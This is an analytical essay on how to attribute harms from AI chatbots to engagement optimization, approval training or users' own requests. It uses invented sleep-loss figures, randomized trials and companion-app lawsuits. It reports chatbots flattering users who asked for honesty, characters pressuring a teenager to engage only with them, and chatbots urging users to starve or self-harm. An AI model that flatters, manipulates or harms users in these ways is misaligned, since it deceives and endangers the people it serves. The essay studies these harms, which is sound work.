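| "What did I do wrong?" | Names his worst mistake | Names a small and forgivable one | Names one mistake and hints at another |

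### Engagement optimization by another name

Some critics would put approval training in the same category as rewarding usage. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery because it encourages people to adopt a product and keep using it. Williams and colleagues observe that training on user satisfaction suits a company's commercial interests. In Chai's comparison of reward models, rewarding satisfaction improved retention more than rewarding conversation length, so a company that wanted users to return would have reason to train on satisfaction even if it left usage out of the reward.

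A company that picks an approval signal for that reason is optimizing for engagement, because it is training the model to raise a measure of usage. The same is true of the choice of HH, to the extent that return visits influenced it. But the argument fails for a developer who rewards approval without wanting or measuring extra use. Accurate answers also bring people back, and that doesn't make training for accuracy a form of engagement optimization.

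Approval and usage can also reward opposite replies. In the farewell experiments, anger kept people writing. A model trained to collect messages might therefore tell the man he was wrong, because he would stay to argue, while a model trained on his ratings would have no reason to provoke him. If an investigator blamed a usage measure for the man's silence towards his brother, and the developer removed every such measure, a model trained on ratings would still tell him what he wanted to hear.

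### A flawed attempt at service

OpenAI's explanation is that it was trying to serve users but measured their wishes badly. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to Georgetown Law, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said it "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's ratings. This explanation has some merit, because ratings contain information about whether an answer met someone's needs, and a developer that ignored them would serve people worse.

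The man's first request fits this explanation well. He wanted comfort and got it, and his thumbs-up accurately recorded that. But the next morning he asked for an honest opinion and again gave a thumbs-up to praise. Training follows his rating rather than his request, so it reinforces the praise instead of the honest opinion he asked for.

Approval training biases a model towards what people like to hear and what they can't check, whereas ordinary measurement error would make it sometimes too harsh and sometimes too kind. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make the problem worse, because a more thorough search finds more answers that people overrate. Even if the company means well, the system's errors are therefore a consistent bias rather than occasional lapses by an otherwise faithful assistant.

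OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help with the man, who regrets the quarrel months later, but only if somebody asks him then. It would do less for people like those in the three-week experiment, who felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot while growing less satisfied with the people around them. The easiest long-term signal to collect is whether users come back, but a developer that used it to measure satisfaction would be optimizing for engagement instead of approval.

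### A source of its own

Approval training is best treated as a third source of harm. When the man asks for honesty and gets praise from a model with no usage measure behind it, the answer to both questions is "no", so the test misses the fault, which is the approval signal. Williams and colleagues explain that a system trained to maximize a reward has an incentive to influence whoever supplies it. Here the user supplies the reward, and the system's replies can change the user's beliefs and moods.

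As with usage, an investigator can look for this source of harm by asking whether the harm would shrink if the developer had built the same system without rewarding it for people's approval. It probably would for the dishonest praise, but probably not for the comfort he asked for the night before, since a faithful assistant would have offered that too.

Users' ratings deserve a separate question, despite the objection that any reward can go wrong and that singling out one source invites an endless list. Paid annotators and AI judges also make mistakes that a model can exploit, but the model usually has no information about the particular annotator who will score it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. It has a good deal of information about the user it is talking to, especially if it has access to earlier conversations, and this made it possible to single out the 2%.

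The effect of training on users' approval is hard to isolate. Nearly every assistant is trained partly on human preferences, and one trained without them might be worse in many other ways. A more practical test compares a version trained with a particular approval signal to the same version trained without it. OpenAI tests many of its training changes separately before combining them, so it may have had that comparison for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal in April 2025. A flattering transcript can't show that the signal caused the flattery, because pre-training or a system prompt could have produced the same words.

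Approval training can also affect what people ask for. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, Fortune (2026) reported, and some of them protested. One wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o made users feel it. Pleas to keep the model may be induced requests, which people make only because of how the system behaved earlier, but they can still be sincere.

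A request for comfort stops being sincere if deception produced it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Suppose the man had spent the previous month asking for honest opinions about his family, and had mistaken the praise he received for fair judgment. By the night of the quarrel he believes that an impartial observer always finds him in the right, and he asks to hear it once more. His message looks sincere when read alone, but approval training partly produced it through the previous month's praise, so the answer to the request question changes from "yes" to "no".

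## Measuring how much each source contributes

When both sources contributed to a harm, an investigator may still need to know how much each contributed. A court dividing damages would want to know this, as would a developer deciding whether removing a usage measure is enough. The two questions give only "yes" or "no" answers, so measuring each contribution requires comparing what happened with several things that could have happened instead.

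### Seven hours of lost sleep

Let H(system, requests) be the harm people suffer when a given system answers a given set of requests. The system is either a plain assistant, built without any usage measure, or a maximizer, built to raise usage. The requests are either the ones people would bring to a plain assistant anyway or the ones they bring after the maximizer has influenced them, which include induced requests. The total harm under the maximizer then splits into three parts:

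H(maximizer, influenced requests) =

- H(plain, ordinary requests)
- plus H(plain, influenced requests) − H(plain, ordinary requests)
- plus H(maximizer, influenced requests) − H(plain, influenced requests).

The top line is the harm a plain assistant would cause. The middle line is the harm added by induced requests, and the bottom line is the harm added by the maximizer's own behaviour.

In an invented example, a group of people talk to a chatbot in the evenings, and the harm is the average number of hours of sleep they lose each week. With a plain assistant, they would lose 2 hours because they enjoy planning trips and writing stories with it late at night. A companion app built to raise usage gets them into the habit of asking for a long talk about their day at bedtime. If a plain assistant answered those extra requests too, they would lose 3 hours. The companion app also gives them a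 reason to stay whenever they say goodnight, and with it they lose 7 hours. Of those 7 hours, 2 come from the requests they would make anyway, 1 from the extra requests, and 4 from the app responding differently than a plain assistant would.

Without the usage measure, the loss would fall from 7 hours to 2, so maximizing use accounts for 5 hours, including the hour from induced requests. The plain assistant accounts for the other 2. If its developer trained it on users' approval, flattery may have caused some of that loss.

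People also ask a plain assistant for more as they get used to it. "Ordinary requests" have to include this growth, or the calculation will attribute to the maximizer habits that would have formed anyway.

### The order of subtraction

The calculation changed the requests first and the system second, but it could equally have changed the system first. Suppose people who brought only their ordinary requests to the companion would lose 4 hours.

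| Hours of sleep lost per week | Plain assistant | Companion built to raise usage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 2 | 4 |
| Influenced requests | 3 | 7 |

Changing the system first adds 2 hours, and changing the requests afterwards adds 3. The total is still 7 hours, but the amount attributed to the companion's behaviour falls from 4 hours to 2, and the amount attributed to induced requests rises from 1 hour to 3.

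The shares change with the order of subtraction because the system and the requests interact. The companion adds 2 hours of lost sleep when people bring ordinary requests and 4 when they bring influenced ones, perhaps because a bedtime talk about feelings gives it more chances to prolong the evening. The 2 extra hours require both the companion's behaviour and the influenced requests, but each order of subtraction assigns them to whichever changes last. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, avoids this by reporting the interaction separately. His method splits the 5 hours of sleep lost to maximizing use into 2 from the companion's behaviour alone, 1 from the influenced requests alone and 2 from the combination.

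Two sources can sometimes cause harm only in combination. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates certain proteins and works with them to attack a disease, though neither the drug nor the proteins have any effect alone. A companion could do harm in the same way if it persuaded people to ask for a nightly serial and then ended every instalment on a cliffhanger. A plain assistant given the same request would finish each instalment, and the companion can't leave a cliffhanger for someone who never asks for a story. All the lost sleep would come from the combination, so dividing it between the requests and the cliffhangers would be arbitrary.

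A company could observe both orders. New users bring their ordinary requests to the companion and lose 4 hours in the first week. The loss grows to 7 hours as the companion changes what they ask for. If the developer then removes the usage measure, the loss drops to 3 hours at once, and then to 2 if the induced requests fade.

A researcher could estimate all four numbers by randomly assigning people to one of the two systems for a month and then moving half of each group to the other. People moved from the companion to the plain assistant would, at least for a while, still make requests that the companion had influenced. Chai's A/B tests compared a suitable pair of systems but did not measure harm. Even a full experiment would give only group averages. Each user experiences only one of the four situations, so an investigator has to estimate the other three from similar users.

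### Varying the model and the topic separately

The closest existing design comes from two trials with 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) independently varied how much a chatbot tried to form a relationship and what people talked to it about.

The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose parameters are public, and trained a "steering vector", a list of numbers that they could add to the model's internal activity. Adding the vector made the model relationship-seeking. It joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and gradually confided in the user. Subtracting the vector made it cold and formal. The trials used five strengths, from −1 to +1. The researchers preferred this method to written instructions because users can persuade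 a model to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style, the steered model hardly changed, while models given only written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths and to either emotional and personal topics or debates about UK policy. They also varied whether the model remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions roughly a month later.

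The table shows the effects in the main trial. All are in points on a 100-point scale except emotional health, which is in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking model, compared with a relationship-avoiding one | Emotional talk, compared with political talk |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.83 | +7.50 |
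| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 | −0.06 |

The topic affected reliance more than the model's manner did, but the manner had more effect on whether people felt understood. Only the topic had a detectable effect on emotional health, and it was small. A drop of 0.06 standard deviations would move an average person about two places down from the middle of a group of 100.

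The reliance questions asked whether people had acted on the AI's advice and whether they wished they could discuss problems with it between sessions. Someone who has been talking about a troubled marriage is more likely to say yes than someone who has been debating policy. The top row therefore doesn't show that requests contribute three times as much to reliance as the system does.

The size of an effect also depends on how much the researchers changed the model. Attachment was strongest at a strength of +0.5 and weaker at +1, so averaging the two understates the effect of the most appealing version. The relationship-avoiding models were colder than most assistants. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaves like theirs at about +0.28. They therefore compare a warm model with an unusually cold one, but the decomposition requires comparing a maximizer with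 an ordinary assistant.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (enjoying it) from wanting it (being driven to seek or continue it). The two usually go together, but in addiction a person can want something more while enjoying it less. This distinction could help identify cumulative harm, because the number of return visits reflects wanting but doesn't show whether enjoyment has declined.

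Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every conversation how likeable and engaging the model was. They measured wanting by asking once a week how sad people were that the week's conversations had finished. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Sadness rose in every group, by an average of 1.92 points a week, and rose faster with relationship-seeking models. People also felt less understood over the weeks.

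The sadness is harder to interpret than the fading enjoyment, because most of the rise came in the final week. By then people knew they were about to lose the model, so they may have been reacting to the end of the study rather than developing a craving. As a behavioural measure, the researchers let people spend extra, unpaid time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. On average, relationship-seeking models did not reliably get more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones, although the moderately warm version got the most.

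Kirk and colleagues then sorted people by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell. Both rose in 45.2% of people and both fell in 18.1%. In 13.8%, liking rose while wanting fell. In the remaining 23.0%, wanting rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues treat this last pattern as a sign of dependency, but it is a four-week trend in answers to a few questions and is weak evidence of whether someone's life has suffered.

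For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person showed the dependency pattern. The figure was also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones. Among people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model, there was one extra case for every 11 people.

#### Whether the two effects reinforce each other

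These figures seem to show that the model and the topic contribute equally and independently. The paper also gives odds ratios, which compare the odds in two groups. The odds of the dependency pattern are the number of people who show it divided by the number who don't. The ratio was 1.28 for relationship-seeking models and 1.27 for emotional talk. Their product is 1.63, close to the 1.70 that the researchers observed for the two together. If the effects were independent, the lost-sleep problem would not arise here, and the order of subtraction would hardly matter.

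But these figures don't show whether the two effects are independent. Each separate effect is an average over the other factor, so the effect of the model's manner includes people who had emotional talks, and the effect of emotional talk includes people who had a warm model. In a balanced experiment, two such averages always add up to the joint effect, however strongly the factors interact. The invented rates below illustrate this.

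| Share showing the dependency pattern | If the effects simply add | If only the combination does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cold model, political talk | 18.5% | 21% |
| Warm model, political talk | 23% | 21% |
| Cold model, emotional talk | 23% | 21% |
| Warm model, emotional talk | 27.5% | 30% |

In both columns, a warm model and emotional talk each raise the rate by an average of 4.5 percentage points, and together they raise it by 9. That means one extra case for every 22 people from each factor and one for every 11 from both, almost exactly what Kirk and colleagues found. The separate odds ratios multiply to 1.66 in both columns. The joint odds ratio is 1.67 in one column and 1.61 in the other, a difference much too small for a trial of this size to detect.

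The two columns would lead to different conclusions about the source. In the left column, a cold model still produces extra cases when people talk about their feelings, and a warm model produces them even when people talk about policy. In the right column, changing either the model's manner or the topic would prevent every extra case. An investigator needs the rate in each of the four groups to tell which column applies.

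### What the trials leave out

The researchers chose the steered model's warmth rather than training the model to raise usage, so the trials show how warmth affects people but not whether training for usage would have produced it. It might have, because people found the moderately warm version the most engaging. But Kirk and colleagues suspect that today's models are warm because they were trained on preferences people express after brief conversations, when warmth is most appealing. In that case, the warmth would come from training for approval. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so some of the effect of warmth may be an effect of flattery.

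The trials also left out the most direct way maximizing use could do harm. The researchers decided how long and how often people talked, so a warmer model could not keep anyone up at night. In the invented example, a ten-minute limit would have removed most of the 4 hours that the companion's behaviour added. A warm model that people can use without limit could therefore do serious harm even if the trials found no effect of warmth on emotional health.

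Emotional talk is likewise only a proxy for a sincere request. The researchers assigned each person either an emotional or a political menu of 25 subjects, and the person chose from it. Someone who discusses a broken friendship because a paid study assigned her to emotional topics may be in a different state from someone who opens a chatbot because she can't stop thinking about one.

The trials offer some evidence about induced requests, which other experiments have rarely examined. People who had talked to relationship-seeking models for a month were 5.83 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month after a single session, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The amount of contact therefore seems to matter, but people weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

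An intention is not yet a request. Emotional talk also raised the same intention by more, 7.50 points averaged over warm and cold models, so talking about feelings may lead people to want more such talks even when the model does nothing to attract them. In the example, any growth in use that a plain assistant would also have caused belongs in the 2 hours, and counting it as induced would overstate the harm from maximizing use.

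### Heavier use and worse outcomes

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The 981 participants could decide how much to use the chatbot, and their conversations came to more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

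None of the assignments had a significant effect. OpenAI notes in its summary that the more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. This is weak evidence against the idea that making a chatbot more engaging always makes it more harmful. But only about a third of the participants would have had each mode, so the trial could have missed small effects. An engaging voice is also a much milder intervention than training a model to prolong conversations.

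People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. At least four explanations would produce this correlation, so it does not by itself show that systems built to maximize use are harmful.

| Explanation | Source of the harm |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's design drew people in, and the long hours hurt them | Maximizing use |
| People had many sincere requests, and the time they spent on them crowded out friends | Faithful request-serving |
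| People who were already lonely turned to the chatbot more | Neither |
| A lost job gave people more free time and made them lonelier | Neither |

Measuring loneliness at the start helps account for people who were already lonely, but not for someone who becomes lonely when their partner leaves in the second week. Problematic use, one of the four outcomes, may also be linked to heavy use partly because the scale for it is likely to measure heavy use itself.

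The correlation has a more basic limitation, which a larger sample would not remove. It compares people who used much the same product, so it can't show what difference the product's design made. Suppose light users would talk to a plain assistant for 10 minutes a day and heavy users for 20, and that designing it to maximize use doubles both. Heavy users would still talk for twice as long as light users, so comparing the two groups would not show that the design had doubled everyone's use.

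Researchers could find out whether heavy use causes harm by randomly limiting how long some people use a chatbot. To learn why the others used it for so long, they would also have to randomly vary whether the chatbot was built to raise usage.

### Harm compared with what

Users lose 2 hours of sleep to the plain assistant only if they would otherwise have gone to bed. They might instead have stayed up texting a friend or watching videos. The table shows how the invented figures change if they would have lost 1 hour of sleep to texting or 3 hours to videos.

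| What people would otherwise have done | Plain assistant | Added by maximizing use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone to bed | +2 | +5 | +7 |
| Texted a friend | +1 | +5 | +6 |
| Watched videos | −1 | +5 | +4 |

The choice of baseline changes the measured harm from faithful service and can even turn it into a benefit. It does not change the measured harm from maximizing use, because that is the difference between two systems, and any baseline subtracted from both cancels out. Percentages are misleading here because maximizing use accounts for 125% of the total in the bottom row, so it is better to report the hours.

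Experiments on loneliness show how much the baseline matters. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the blogger benmtappin describes one in which people spent 15 minutes talking to the language model GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, and the other two activities did not reduce it. The chatbot therefore looks helpful compared with YouTube and no better than a stranger. He argues more broadly that both the sign and the size of an effect can depend on the comparison. He raises the same point about the sycophancy experiments, since a sympathetic friend might flatter people as much as a chatbot does.

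In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) assigned 296 first-semester students to spend two weeks texting a random fellow student every day, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Sam did no more for loneliness than journaling, though students were in a better mood after talking to it. Students who used Sam in place of texting a classmate would therefore miss some relief from loneliness, but those who used it in place of a journal would not. The researchers point out that students have many chances to meet people, and that a chatbot might do more for isolated older people.

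Another product can serve as the baseline. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Replika made no overall difference to their loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. But a study of ten minutes' use a day is weak evidence about people who spend their evenings with a companion.

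The fall in emotional health in Kirk and colleagues' main trial also depends on which group is used as the baseline. After a month, people who had emotional talks with the AI were 0.06 standard deviations below those who had political talks, but no different from people who had spoken to it only once. The people who talked about politics had improved. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional talks may have kept people from a benefit they could have had elsewhere, rather than harming them directly. This interpretation relies on a comparison between two trials, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between them.

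The right baseline depends on who is asking. For a particular user, it is what she would probably have done with the time, and her habits before she began using the chatbot are the best guide. A regulator deciding whether to allow a product needs to know what most of its users would do instead. A developer choosing between two versions can compare them directly, without an outside baseline.

A regulator also has to consider where people would go if one company removed its usage measure. If some users of the companion in the example moved to a rival and lost 6 hours of sleep using it, removing the measure would save them 1 hour instead of 5. The harm from maximizing use would still be 5 hours, because the usage question compares the product with a plain version of itself.

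Widespread use of chatbots can also change the baseline. As benmtappin observes, the friend someone would have called may also be busy with a chatbot. A study that compares using a chatbot with spending the evening alone could then find that the chatbot helps, even if chatbots are part of the reason the person would have been alone.

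## Attributing the harms reported from companion apps

Most of what the public knows about harm from companion apps comes from lawsuits, regulators and news reports. Nobody ran an experiment on the people involved, so an investigator can't measure how much each cause contributed to the harm and has to apply the two questions to incomplete records.

Those records differ in how much they prove. A lawsuit begins with allegations, which are one side's claims. If the parties settle, the suit ends without a court deciding whether those claims were true. A finding is a court's or regulator's ruling on the evidence. Among the cases below, only Italy's fine against the maker of Replika rests on a finding, and that finding concerns privacy law.

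| Case | Most likely source | Confidence | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer, 14 (Character.AI) | Both sources for his attachment, and a missing safeguard for the response to his suicidal messages | Low for the attachment, moderate for the safeguard | Test results showing whether possessive characters raised use |
| Juliana Peralta, 13 (Character.AI) | A missing safeguard | Moderate | A record that the company held back crisis warnings because they reduced use |
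| Hostile replies (Character.AI) | Neither source | Low | The character's description and the messages before the insult |
| Dependence on Replika | Request, perhaps with some contribution from usage | Low | A/B tests of Replika's intimate messages |
| Grief when Replika dropped erotic role-play | Neither source for the loss, request for the attachment | Moderate | A record that Replika's maker chose erotic replies because they raised use |

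### What Character.AI measured

Character.AI lets users create characters by writing a name, a description and some sample dialogue, and they can publish these characters for others to chat with. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the state's suit against the company and its founders, puts use at more than 20 million people and more than 2 billion minutes a month. That is about 100 minutes per person each month, which suggests fairly light use on average, though some people could still be spending hours a day on the app.

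Kentucky alleges that Character.AI designed its characters to entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". As evidence, the state says that the company tracks use by age group (including children under 13), creates new characters to match demand, and fine-tunes its model on users' data. This is weak evidence that the company optimized for use, since a company can track use without optimizing for it, and fine-tuning on users' chats could serve many purposes.

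Kentucky blacked out many specific allegations in January and filed an unredacted version in October. In the Reuters article *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, Horwitz (2026) describes the newly visible passages. Those he quotes are hostile chatbot replies, which are more relevant to the company's safeguards than to how it trained or chose its models.

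Character.AI's own data scientists have provided better evidence in *How Character.ai scales AI entertainment with AI experimentation*, a customer story from Statsig, which sells software for A/B tests. The team behind the text models measures success through "subjective signals like engagement and safety". Sri Lacoul, a staff data scientist, calls live experiments "the tiebreaker" for deciding which models would best serve users. The company tests nearly every change that users can see, and had run more than 500 experiments so far that year.

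This puts Character.AI in the second row of the evidence table, among companies that use a usage measure to help choose between versions. But the customer story is undated, and it doesn't define engagement or explain how staff weigh it against safety. It says the company has relied on user feedback since it began, but an investigator would need to confirm that the company used engagement to choose the particular models that Setzer and Peralta talked to.

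Engagement also influenced the design of the network. The software firm ZenML reports, in a summary of Character.AI's engineering, that the company adopted multi-query attention, a technique that makes a model cheaper to run, after finding that it did not hurt engagement much. Character.AI was trying to cut costs without losing much engagement, which is a weaker form of selection than picking whichever version raises use most.

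The venture capital firm a16z, which invested in Character.AI, praised the product for a conversational empathy that "captures and holds the consumer's attention". It predicted that companies able to feed engagement back into their models would be among the biggest winners. These statements are evidence of motive, but no public document shows that Character.AI trained its models on a reward like Chai's, which favoured replies that kept users writing.

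### Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued that October, and the Kentucky Attorney General retells her account. Within a month or two after he started using Character.AI, his parents noticed that he had become withdrawn and spent more time alone in his room. He began having problems at school and was diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder. He paid for a subscription, had sexual conversations with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them, "Dany". According to the suit, a chatbot encouraged him to engage only with it and echoed his suicidal thoughts when he expressed them.

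He chose the character and seems to have wanted a romance, so he got some of what he had asked for. Nothing Kentucky quotes suggests that he asked for a partner who would discourage other relationships. There is also reason to doubt that his later requests were sincere. He wrote in his journal that when he and the character were apart, both of them "get really depressed and go crazy". If he kept returning because the character had told him it suffered in his absence, the app was pressuring him, and those requests were not sincere.

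The model could have learned the character's possessiveness from romantic fiction, the person who wrote the character could have asked for it, or the company could have kept a model that behaved this way because people used it more. The farewell audit of Character.AI leaves the same explanations open. The company did choose models partly by engagement, and this probably contributed to his attachment, but the link remains a guess until someone can examine the experiments.

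Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. According to her parents' suit, she bonded with Hero, a chatbot based on a video game character, and it told her how much it loved her. Kentucky also cites a *60 Minutes* report that 10 to 20 characters started chats with her, many of them sexually explicit. According to the same report, she mentioned her intention to kill herself 55 times, and the app did not alert her parents or seek other help.

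If the characters started the sexual conversations, she did not ask for them, so that part of the harm didn't come from a chatbot doing what she asked. Designing the chatbot to maximize use might explain it, since a character that makes advances may keep some users writing, but nobody has published a test of this. A simpler explanation for the app's failure to respond to 55 mentions of suicide is that nobody had built a system to detect them, which could happen whether or not the developer was trying to maximize use.

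Character.AI and Google settled the suit by Setzer's mother in January 2026, along with suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, without admitting liability. Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, says it played no part in developing the products. No court ruled on whether the chatbots contributed to either death. Suicide usually has more than one cause, and the public record consists largely of the families' allegations.

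### Safeguards that came later

On the day Setzer's mother sued, Character.AI announced a pop-up that directs users to a suicide-prevention line when they type certain phrases. It also announced a notice after an hour of continuous use and changes to the models that minors talked to. In December 2024 it restricted the characters available to minors. From March 2025 parents could see how much time a child spent with each character, but could not read the conversations. According to Kentucky, the app accepted any date of birth a user entered until late 2025.

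Both deaths came before these changes, which supports the view that safeguards were missing but doesn't explain why. Haste may have been one reason. Kentucky quotes Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, as describing a plan to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". A company in a hurry can neglect safety without looking at usage figures. But if staff had dropped a crisis pop-up because it shortened sessions, the answer to the usage question would change to "yes".

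In November 2025 the company stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18. A spokesperson told the Kentucky Lantern that this went much further than the law required (*Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth*, 2026). Kentucky alleges in its suit that children can still get in with a false birthdate, and that Stories, a feature still open to minors, shows romantic relationships and violence.

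Even if teenagers clearly improved after Character.AI banned them from open-ended chat, a before-and-after comparison could not identify the source of the harm. The ban removed both the conversations teenagers had asked for and anything the company had done to prolong them. To separate the two, Character.AI would have had to keep open-ended chat for some teenagers but switch them to a model chosen without considering engagement.

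### Replies that told users to starve

The hostile replies in Kentucky's unredacted filing date from 2025. In one, a chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and told them to starve themselves. In another, a chatbot encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. A third user told the company's help center that a character had mocked them as a mentally ill child and urged them to kill themselves.

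These replies are hard to attribute to a chatbot doing what it was asked, because someone who admits to feeling ugly is not asking for abuse. Engagement optimization also explains them poorly, because such replies drive people away or prompt complaints, and a company that chose its models by return visits would have reason to remove them. Anger did prolong conversations in the farewell experiments, so a system that only counted messages might reward an insult, but there is no evidence that Character.AI counted messages without also checking whether people came back.

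A model can learn to produce cruel replies from its training text even if no one rewards them. In a suit over an autistic 17-year-old and another child, two Texas families blamed a chatbot's "underlying data and design" for favouring sensational and violent responses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Autistic Teen’s Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder* (2024). If the data caused such replies, the remaining fault is that no filter stopped them.

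The person who wrote the character may also have caused the harm, whereas general-purpose assistants mostly have no such author. Suppose a teenager writes a school bully for a story and publishes it. A stranger opens the character after reading only its name and greeting, and the bully insults her weight. Only the author asked for cruelty. The request question concerns the user who was harmed, so the author's instructions don't make the answer "yes". Even if she had wanted a scene with a bully, she would no longer have been asking for insults once she stopped acting and began to talk about her real body.

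Some characters give users what they came for. Kentucky cites a 2024 news investigation in which a reporter, posing as a 16-year-old, talked to a character that promoted anorexia. The character urged an extreme diet, and the platform showed a warning only afterwards. People who seek out such a character often want this encouragement. In their case, the harm comes from what they asked for, and the company is at fault for letting the character provide it.

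Horwitz reports that it is unclear how the chats in Kentucky's filing came about. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, the technology journalist Oberoi (October 2026) describes trying and failing to get similar replies. That is weak evidence about the 2025 chats, because the company had added safeguards since those chats and one person can try only a few of the more than 100 million characters on the platform.

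### The bankruptcy and the records

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It listed assets and liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million (Abraham, 2026, *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*). By then it had shifted its focus to very short dramas, according to TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (2026).

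In December Character.AI announced that it would sell its app and business to Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund. The price is $24.7 million in cash, or $32 million with other consideration, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney would pay $20 million for a technology license. Character.AI told the court it had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month. A judge still has to approve the sales, at a hearing set for December 7.

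The sale matters for attribution because the buyer would take over much of the evidence. In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the terms of the auction. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) describes chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them belonging to registered minors. The records include risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. The attorneys general also complain that the company told bidders about safety failures it had not disclosed to the court or the states.

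Those scores could change the analysis of individual cases. If the company had flagged a child as at risk and the chats then continued as before, the investigator would be examining a safeguard that failed or that staff ignored, not the lack of one. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* reports that the company has since said no accounts or data of users under 18 will go to the buyer. That protects the children's privacy, but investigators would still need somewhere to access the chats and the results of the company's experiments.

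### Complaints against Replika

In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate Replika's maker, Luka. They alleged that Luka advertised deceptively and designed Replika to make users emotionally dependent. Their examples included blurred romantic images that users had to pay to see and invitations to upgrade during emotional conversations. The complaint contains allegations rather than findings.

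The examples are better evidence of an attempt to raise revenue than to raise use. A man who buys a subscription in an emotional moment brings in revenue even if he never opens the app again. If he regrets the purchase, a sales tactic is at fault, which we would miss by asking only whether the app was built to maximize use. Replika's messages of affection are more relevant to dependence, but the experiments that would show how the app came to send them are not public.

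In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for processing the data and had no working age checks, although the company said that minors could not use the service. The finding is good evidence of a missing safeguard, but it doesn't establish that Luka built Replika to increase use, which the regulator was not examining.

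### Grief for a companion that changed

Also in February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika. Users wrote that their companions had turned cold or become someone else, and moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February 1. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that users who felt their companion had lost its identity tended to mourn it and to value the new version less.

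The loss itself came neither from maximizing use nor from doing what users asked. Users had not asked for the feature to be dropped, and a company that cared only about usage would have had little reason to drop a feature that people loved. A company that ignored usage could have caused the same grief by making the same change.

The attachment that made the loss painful came mainly from what users had wanted, since many had asked for a lover and got one. But shortly before the removal, other users had complained that Replika made sexual advances they did not want. Because some users mourned the loss of a feature that others had never asked for, an investigator has to determine separately for each user whether they had requested it.

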